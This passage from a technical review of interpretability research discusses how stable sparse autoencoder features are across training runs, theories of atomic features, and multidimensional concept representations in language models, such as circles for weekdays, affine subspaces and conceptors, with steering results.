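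Crowding also casts doubt on the stable features, because if many vectors point in similar directions, a feature might pass the threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) checked this in Pythia-70M by comparing the activations of matched features across tokens. Their strengths had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, which indicates that the matched features were the same.

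Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours were more stable, contrary to their expectation. A feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary predicted with an AUROC of 0.82 whether it would reappear in another run, compared with 0.61 for how often it was active. A classifier combining six such statistics reached 0.87. Someone with only one SAE can therefore estimate, without training more, which of its features would reappear. The same classifier reached 0.77 on GPT-2 when the statistics were rescaled to GPT-2's own averages and spreads, but did worse than chance without the rescaling.

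### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about finding a network's true features. The same three researchers had worked out how many features a network can store, and they use the same model here: a representation is the sum of its features' directions, each multiplied by a strength. They call the features "atomic" and assume that there are M of them, with at most K strengths above zero for any one text. They also assume that no combination of up to 2K atoms nearly cancels out:

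‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries

where A has the atoms' directions as its columns. This makes the strengths unique. If two sets of K strengths, z and z′, gave the same representation, then A(z − z′) would be zero. Since z − z′ has at most 2K nonzero entries, it would have to be zero too.

Their first theorem, about the directions, applies when every set of K atoms occurs together in some texts, in sufficiently varied amounts. Any other dictionary with M features and at most K active at once must then contain the same features in a different order. Every dictionary needs at least K active features for some texts, and one with fewer than M features in total needs at least 2K. Peng and colleagues compare this to a vocabulary. If you replace "tree" and "sidewalk" with one word for a tree beside a sidewalk, you need a second word, "no-sidewalk", to describe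 a tree on its own.

The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet. With 100,000 atoms and K = 64, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ possible combinations, and some make no sense, such as one that would require a text to be entirely in French and entirely in Japanese. The theorem also requires perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve.

A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers SAEs that are too small and only approximate. If pᵢ is the share of texts in which atom i is active, an SAE with m features recovers that atom whenever

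pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. Larger SAEs leave a smaller remainder, so they recover more atoms, starting with the most common. The theorem no longer requires every combination to occur, but each atom must sometimes appear without each of the others. The SAE also has to allow K active features, and its loss has to be within a constant factor of the best possible for its size.

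The guarantee is weak. If the share of texts in which an atom appears falls as the inverse square of the atom's rank, the number of atoms that must be recovered grows only as √m, where m is the number of features. Going from 4,096 to 131,072 features would multiply the number recovered by less than six. The theory predicts that some features persist, but not how many.

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts:

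- **Features in small SAEs should persist in all larger ones.** Of the 4,096 features in one size of SAE, 73% had a match in each of the five larger SAEs for Google's Gemini embedding model and 69% for a model based on Llama.
- **SAEs trained on different texts should share features.** Between 26% and 59% of features matched, depending on the pair of text collections. For principal components, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%.
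- **Large SAEs should recover both broad and narrow features.** In tests on the first letters of words, on places and on species, average accuracy at every level of the hierarchy was highest in the two largest sizes.

More common features were also more likely to persist, as the theory requires. The comparison with principal components is less informative because components with similar variance can rotate freely. A better baseline for the second prediction would be two SAEs of the same size trained on the same texts with different seeds.

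Peng and colleagues did compare seeds at three other sizes for the Gemini model:

| Features in SAE | Matched in another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) |

At 32,768 features, changing the seed leaves nearly as many features unmatched as changing the size does. The table also helps reconcile the theory with Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that SAEs diverge as they grow, because the number of matched features keeps rising even as their share falls.

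Researchers can check recovery directly by using artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features and trained four types of SAE with the correct size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of them and the other types only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, which fits the recovery principle. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three types almost none. Those three explained only about 67% of the variance, although the true features would have explained nearly all of it. Their training had stopped far from the best solution, so the theorem's condition on the loss did not hold. In a real network nobody knows the best possible loss, so an SAE could fail this way without anyone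 noticing.

### Feature splitting

A broad feature in a small SAE often splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE. Many researchers took this as evidence against a fixed set of true features, since the features found seem to depend on how finely the SAE divides the space. Peng and colleagues found that the broad feature can reappear. The table tracks the Gemini model's feature for words that start with "a", giving the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activated it.

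| Features in SAE | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 features, "ab", "ap" and "as" had features of their own, and the general feature was mostly inactive on those words.

Peng and colleagues explain this with mixtures of atoms, which they call molecules. Suppose a network has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with only one feature for them learns mostly "pet". With two features, it does best by learning "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so that each text needs only one active feature, but then no feature responds to pets in general. With three features, it can learn the atoms separately.

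The number of active features (k) may matter more than the size of the dictionary. The small SAEs had k = 32 and the largest had k = 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the small ones k = 128 too, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore result mainly from allowing too few active features. The direct evidence for molecules is more circular, because Peng and colleagues used the features of the largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, so each of those features consists of one "atom" by definition.

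### Why the percentages differ so much

Studies of seed dependence report that from under 2% to over 90% of features are stable across seeds. Two of these studies used the same layer of the same network, Pythia-70M. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable with k = 64, while Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found that fewer than 2% were stable in standard TopK SAEs.

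| Study | Network | Features in SAE | What counts as a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | same partner for encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | any close decoder vector | 75% on average |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | a close decoder vector in both other runs | 64% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 32,768 | one-to-one decoder match | 54% |
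| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | same partner for encoder and decoder, three seeds | under 2% |

The stricter rule explains only part of the gap for Pythia-70M, since fewer than 10% of Jedryszek and Crook's features passed on the decoder alone. Training time could explain much of the rest. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Sparsity also matters. When Lim and colleagues used k = 256 instead of 64, only 3% of all their features were stable, and most of the dictionary was rarely active.

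Some studies report an average similarity instead of the share of features that pass a threshold. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely measure consistency between runs. They report an average of 0.80 for TopK SAEs. That average could arise if every feature had a cosine of 0.80, in which case all would pass the 0.7 threshold, or if half had a cosine of 1 and half 0.6, in which case only 50% would pass.

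The figures for embedding models may not apply to language-model activations, because an embedding summarises a whole text, while an activation belongs to a single token. Many of the unstable features in GPT-2 respond to word fragments, which may matter less in an embedding. Peng and colleagues name language-model activations as a natural next test.

Comparing SAEs of different sizes would also test two explanations of the features that don't reappear across training runs. If these features are combinations of simpler ones, larger SAEs with enough active features should replace them with the simpler, stable features, but if they are arbitrary axes in a crowded region, they should remain unstable at any size. Gerasimov and colleagues found mixed results. Making the dictionary four times as large reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% in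 layer 7 of Pythia-160M. A fair test would increase the number of active features along with the dictionary size.

### Training for stability

The simplest way to get more stable features is to choose another type of SAE, usually at the cost of a worse reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on GPT-2:

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
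|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 10% | 52% |
| Hierarchical TopK, trained for several values of k at once | 64 | 0.88 | 3% | 72% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold per feature | 58 | 0.88 | 3% | 62% |

They avoided most of this drawback by combining runs. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. During training, though, some features drifted towards directions that reappear less often, so unstable directions must be of some use for reconstruction.

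Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights. Among features still in use, the share found in all three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also shut down about 90% of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features at k = 40, so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage suggests, from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but have not yet compared their results with an ordinary SAE of that size.

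They also report that steering succeeded in 13% of attempts with the penalty and 6% without it, counting only features for which a language model could produce a valid description. Without the penalty, all 300 sampled features had a valid description, but with it only 185 of 300 did. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 8%.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that even a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable feature strengths. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and an SAE may use two features at a time. It can write the activation (1.4, 1.4) as 1.4 times each of the first two vectors or as the sum of the last two. Both are exact, and they share no features. Two SAEs with identical directions could therefore represent the same text with different features.

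Nelson and colleagues showed that the strengths become nearly unique if features that occur together in the data are close to perpendicular. They trained SAEs to approximately meet this condition, and allowed negative strengths so that the dictionary doesn't need separate vectors for opposites. These SAEs were more stable than standard TopK SAEs and had lower reconstruction error.

### Random networks with plausible labels

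A feature with a convincing description may reveal nothing about what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model described each feature and used the description to judge which tokens activated the feature. For the largest model, the descriptions of features from the random copies were about as accurate as those from the trained network. Accuracy fell nearly to chance in a control where every token received new random numbers each time it appeared.

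The control suggests that features can get their meaning from the text itself. A random network still gives the same word the same input vector each time, and an SAE can find that regularity. Most features from the random networks responded to one token or a few, whereas features from the trained network responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks, but their result shows that an accurate label isn't enough to tell whether a feature is a learned concept or a pattern already present in the text.

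Other standard tests have the same weakness. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with the decoder directions frozen at random values. In one setting, the best single feature identified concepts such as sentiment or a text's language with 70% accuracy, whether the directions were random or learned. Among more than 70,000 features, one will probably correlate with almost any concept. Random directions explained less of the variance, 0.58 compared with 0.85 for learned ones in one type of SAE, and were somewhat worse for editing facts. Most of the gap in these tests disappeared when they let the directions move slightly, to a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

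Reappearance across seeds separates trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features were stable, although many still had accurate descriptions. Stability is therefore a useful check on a label, but it is easier to pass than it looks. Gerasimov, Lim, and Paulo and Belrose each trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order, which probably makes the features more alike. Each also kept the language model the same, so a feature could reappear in all 96 dictionaries and still be missing from a GPT-2 trained from another seed. Peng and colleagues give a first indication of how many features would reappear in a different network. Of the 131,072 features in their largest SAEs, about 11,000, or 8%, had a counterpart in the other embedding model that was active on largely the same texts.

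## Days, beliefs and other concepts that need several dimensions

A direction can also change between analyses because no single direction represents the concept. The best-known example is the days of the week, which several language models arrange in a circle. A circle takes two dimensions, so the direction a researcher finds depends on which days they compare.

### Seven points on a circle

Suppose the days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle, in calendar order. Neighbouring days are then 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart, and the direction from one day to the next turns by the same angle at each step. The difference Tuesday − Monday therefore doesn't work as a "next day" direction for the other days.

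| Difference | Angle from Tuesday − Monday | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday − Tuesday, Monday − Sunday | 51° | 0.62 |
| Thursday − Wednesday, Sunday − Saturday | 103° | −0.22 |
| Friday − Thursday, Saturday − Friday | 154° | −0.90 |

Adding the vector Tuesday − Monday to Friday gives a point closest to Thursday rather than Saturday, so the vector does not represent "next day" for every day of the week.

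Averaging more pairs doesn't help, because the seven differences lead once round the circle:

(Tuesday − Monday) + (Wednesday − Tuesday) + … + (Monday − Sunday) = 0

If a researcher leaves out the last pair, the other six average to (Sunday − Monday)/6, which points from Monday to the day before it. Leaving out another pair gives another direction. Principal component analysis with random signs recovers the plane of the circle, but the differences spread equally in every direction within it, so sampling noise decides which line comes first. (SAE features can have the same ambiguity when their subspace recurs across runs but their axes don't.)

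What the pairs share is a rotation by 51.4 degrees:

next day = [[0.62, −0.78], [0.78, 0.62]] · day

The average activations for a concept with k values differ along at most k − 1 dimensions. For a two-valued concept, the averages differ along a single line. For the seven days of the week, they could differ along up to six dimensions, but if they lie on a circle, they differ along only two.

### Does the model compute with the circle?

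Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles with sparse autoencoders. They grouped the autoencoders' features by similar direction, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the principal components. Days and months formed circles in calendar order in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, since the first measured how strongly the group was active.

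To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. These models therefore take the starting day from the circle. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 problems, about as many as guessing would, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

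The plane found with the SAE was also more stable across layers than one fitted directly to the task. Engels and colleagues scored each intervention by the log odds of the original answer against the new one, so a lower score means a more effective intervention. In layer 8, the fitted plane scored −2.58 and the SAE plane −2.01. When they applied the same planes in layer 6, the fitted plane scored 0.03 and the SAE plane −2.32.

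A model whose activations place the days of the week on a circle doesn't necessarily add days by rotating around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers such calendar questions with ordinary base-10 addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The components it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, not every 12.

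### Spokes instead of a ring

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found little evidence in Llama-3.1-8B that the points between two days on the circle are meaningful. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts Monday's activation towards Tuesday, as if the circle were a clock. In the 2026 tests, clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long step along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

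Prompts that left the model uncertain between two days didn't produce activations in the gaps between those days either. As a prompt moved from certainty to an even split between two days, the activations moved 21% to 27% of the way towards the centre along one day's spoke. Steering the layer 2 activations around the circle changed later layers little near each day and a lot between days. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. The steering result is weaker evidence than the others, because much of the pattern came from the model's output scores for the names of the days.

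They also measured how much the surrounding text changes the activation for a day. In excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. But when they swapped the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of all seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23. Context mostly shifts all the days together, so differences between days are more stable if researchers compute them within the same context.

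### Affine subspaces

Unlike days, animals or countries have no natural order to suggest a shape. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, represents such concepts by flat regions that need not pass through the origin. Each point in the region has the form

p = Lq + b

where the columns of L are k perpendicular directions of length 1, q contains k coefficients, and b is an offset. The paper steers a model by drawing random points from the region, so that it mentions many different animals and not always the same one.

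In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They recorded activations just before the model would name an example, such as "Egypt". For their affine methods, b is the average of these activations. One way to find L is to compute the differences between the averages for individual values and keep the main directions. To steer, they moved the activation part of the way to a random point in the region. They scored the responses as in AxBench but added a fourth rating, for the variety of examples. The highest possible score is 2.

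| Method | Six concepts, Gemma-3-1B | Days, Gemma-3-1B | Days, Gemma-3-27B | Days, Llama-3.1-8B | Days, Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single difference of means | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Affine subspace from differences of means | 1.59 | 1.81 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Curve through all the days | – | – | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days left out | – | – | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
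| Prompting | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

Most of the large gain over a single direction probably doesn't come from the extra dimensions. Scores for the affine methods hardly changed between 1 and 16 dimensions, so a single line with a good offset did nearly as well. In Gemma-3-1B, random points scattered in all directions around the average, with no L, still scored 1.39, though they did much worse in the other three models. The single directions had no offset, and the sampling formula gave them a negative multiple half of the time, which pushes the model away from the concept. Adding a positive multiple, the usual way of steering, produced less variety in these experiments.

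Appapogu and colleagues rank the curve through all seven days as the best method for days overall, though it was clearly the best only in Gemma-3-27B. In Llama, the flat subspace did better. If the spaces between the days are empty, as Gupta and colleagues found, sampling from them is unlikely to help.

### Conceptors

A projection either keeps a direction or drops it. A conceptor, which Herbert Jaeger introduced in 2014, keeps each direction to a different degree. It is the matrix

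C = R(R + λI)⁻¹

where R is the covariance matrix of the examples, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the conceptor shrinks activations. Along a principal axis with variance r, it multiplies the activation by r/(r + λ). With λ = 1, axes with variances of 9, 1 and 0.1 get multipliers of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.09. A projection onto the top two axes would use 1, 1 and 0.

If the examples come equally from both sides of a contrast, R is the average covariance within the two sides plus ¼δδᵀ, where δ is the difference of means. A conceptor therefore preserves the concept along with anything else that varies among the examples. In the two-number example at the start of the report, the conceptor's leading axis is tilted 29 degrees from the difference of means towards the noise.

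*The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies sentiment, political leaning and expressions of depression in five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. It contrasts each concept with three alternatives to test how the result depends on the comparison. For example, "I found the film wonderfully engaging" can be contrasted with a negative opinion of the film, a neutral description or a statement of indifference.

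Five models, three concepts and three alternatives make 45 comparisons. In each, the researchers fitted a conceptor with ten directions and a single difference of means to some topics, then measured how much of the difference of means δ for other topics survived:

fidelity = 1 − ‖Mδ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖²

Here M is either the conceptor or the projection onto the single direction. For the projection, fidelity equals the squared cosine between the direction from the training topics and the one from the new topics, so it measures how stable the direction is across topics. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

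| Concept | Compared with | Single direction | Conceptor | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | flourishing | 23% | 67% | 44 |
| Depression | ordinary functioning | 35% | 68% | 34 |
| Depression | explicit absence | 80% | 84% | 4 |
| Positive sentiment | negative opinion | 24% | 26% | 2 |
| Positive sentiment | neutral description | 53% | 63% | 10 |
| Positive sentiment | indifference | 88% | 89% | 1 |
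| Left-leaning policy | right-leaning policy | 14% | 28% | 14 |
| Left-leaning policy | neutral description | 62% | 77% | 15 |
| Left-leaning policy | undecided | 58% | 74% | 15 |

The conceptor had higher fidelity in 44 of the 45 comparisons, and in 40 of them the 95% interval for the gain was entirely above zero. Averaged over models and alternatives, the gain was 19 percentage points for depression, 10 for political leaning and 4 for sentiment. The exception was positive versus negative sentiment in OLMo-3-7B, where the conceptor scored 4% and the single direction 19%. The conceptor did worse there because the concept lay mostly outside the ten directions along which the examples varied most.

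Changing the alternative often mattered more than changing the method. For depression in Llama, a fidelity of 23% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.48, and a fidelity of 80% to about 0.90. But a more stable direction isn't necessarily better. The examples of explicit absence include "My usual hobbies have not lost their ordinary appeal", and if many of them contain a negation, the direction may partly represent the word "not". Conversely, "left" against "right" may be unstable because the two sides disagree about different things on each policy.

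### Better reconstruction, but not better reading

The extra directions preserve real structure. For sentiment and political leaning, directions from texts that express the concept preserved more of the contrast than the same number from neutral texts on the same topics. But when Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the two sides apart, the one-dimensional difference-of-means component beat twenty conceptor directions in 25 of 30 settings.

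A conceptor limited to its leading direction steered generated text slightly better than the full conceptor. A language model judged that the steered response expressed the target more strongly than the unsteered one in 50% of cases with the single direction and 47% with the full conceptor, compared with 13% for adding a difference of means and 74% for prompting. The conceptors' advantage over addition thus seems to come from how they change the activation and which axis they choose, not from the number of dimensions.

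One difference is that addition shifts every input the same way. It strengthens positive sentiment in positive texts but weakens negative sentiment in negative ones. A conceptor can instead push each activation away from the midpoint m between the two sides:

h′ = h + tC(h − m)

where t sets the strength. With twenty directions, this strengthened both sides on average in all 30 settings tested, measured by a classifier's scores. With a neutral alternative in place of the opposite one, it did so in only seven. But applying the same formula to the single difference-of-means line also strengthened both sides on average in every setting, though less consistently across topics.

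### Beliefs on a curve

Concepts with continuous values offer a better test of curved shapes than days do. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, so they could be read as its belief about the mean and standard deviation. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a smooth curve. Probes for the mean worked only locally. For example, one trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve.

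Curvature matters for steering because a straight path between two points on a curve leaves the curve. On the circle of days, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is 0.22 of the radius from the centre, far from any day. Sarfati and colleagues steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700 by adding part of the difference between the average activations for the two. When the predicted mean reached 500, the predicted distribution was much too wide. One possible reason is that the halfway point represents uncertainty about which of the two original distributions applies. An even mixture of them has a standard deviation of 224, compared with 100 for each original.

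Steering along a curve through the average activations kept the standard deviation much closer to 100, though Sarfati and colleagues show this improvement only in plots and give no summary number. They also steered with a set of probe directions that changed along the curve, but this kept the standard deviation steady only for means between about 300 and 500. These experiments used lists of numbers, where intermediate values exist and the researchers could record activations for them.

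### Emotions while reading a story

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) looked for similar paths in ordinary language. After each sentence of a short story, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate the story so far from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. Separately, they recorded the activation at the end of each sentence without asking for ratings. When a character fell into a hole and later rescued the creatures trapped there, both the ratings and activations moved from a happy region to a sad one and back.

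Goodfire's account of this study, *Meandering on Manifolds*, describes stories as moving along a curved surface of emotions. The evidence for curvature is weak, because the maps come from UMAP, a method that distorts distances to fit the data into two dimensions. Linear probes predicted the ratings on new stories with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activation changes as the story unfolds, but a fixed direction for each emotion still seems to measure that emotion well.

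The distances between the six emotions on the map of ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with those on the map of activations, but six emotions give only 15 distances, and a control set of arbitrary concepts also reached 0.71. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, and how far these effects spread was correlated with the distances on the map (r = 0.65). Steering with a difference of means affected other emotions less than steering with probe weights did, but its largest effect on the intended emotion was also smaller.

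### The case for a single direction

A single direction is much easier to estimate than several. In Llama-3.1-8B, one direction has 4,096 numbers and ten have about ten times as many. The covariance matrix behind a conceptor has 8.4 million distinct entries, which researchers may have to estimate from a few hundred sentences. Shrinkage compensates for some of the shortage of data. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues estimated a contrast from one sentence per side, in all 60 settings a conceptor removed more of the noise than a projection onto the same twenty directions. With the largest samples for sentiment, leaving the estimate unfiltered worked better than either method.

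One direction is also often enough for a two-valued concept, such as whether a model refuses a request. Extra dimensions can still matter for these concepts, as with polarity for truth or the plane around the steering vector in the cylindrical account. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features and found few interpretable multidimensional features beyond the circles for dates. They could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

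### Testing a richer shape for overfitting

A more flexible shape will nearly always fit the examples better, so it needs to be tested on something other than that fit. Holding out random sentences is a weak test if every value of the concept still appears in the training data. Appapogu and colleagues left out individual animals and whole categories, such as all mammals, and counted how often steering produced examples that were not in the training data. For animals in Gemma-3-1B, the affine difference of means produced 72 such examples and the single direction produced 41.

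The competing methods should also have equal capacity. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared the full conceptor with simpler versions that left out the difference in means, the differences in spread between the two sides, or both. The full version reconstructed new contrasts better in all 270 comparisons, but it also let more of every activation through. After they scaled all versions to the same total strength, the full version did better in 137 comparisons and worse in 133.

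A proposed shape should also make predictions that a simpler one doesn't. A smooth closed curve can pass through any seven points, so a good fit to the days is not evidence for the curve. The order of the days is better evidence. Seven points can be arranged in a circle in 360 ways, and Gupta and colleagues found that the shortest route through the average activations always followed the order of the week. The curve also predicts that the points between days mean something, but that prediction failed.

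Finally, researchers can compute the subspace again from new data and compare the two versions as wholes. If U and V contain k perpendicular directions of length 1 for each version, their overlap is

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

where the numerator adds up the squared cosines between all pairs of directions. The overlap is 1 whenever both versions span the same space, even if their individual directions don't match. For random subspaces in d dimensions the expected overlap is k/d, which rises with every added direction, so a baseline with shuffled labels needs the same number of directions.
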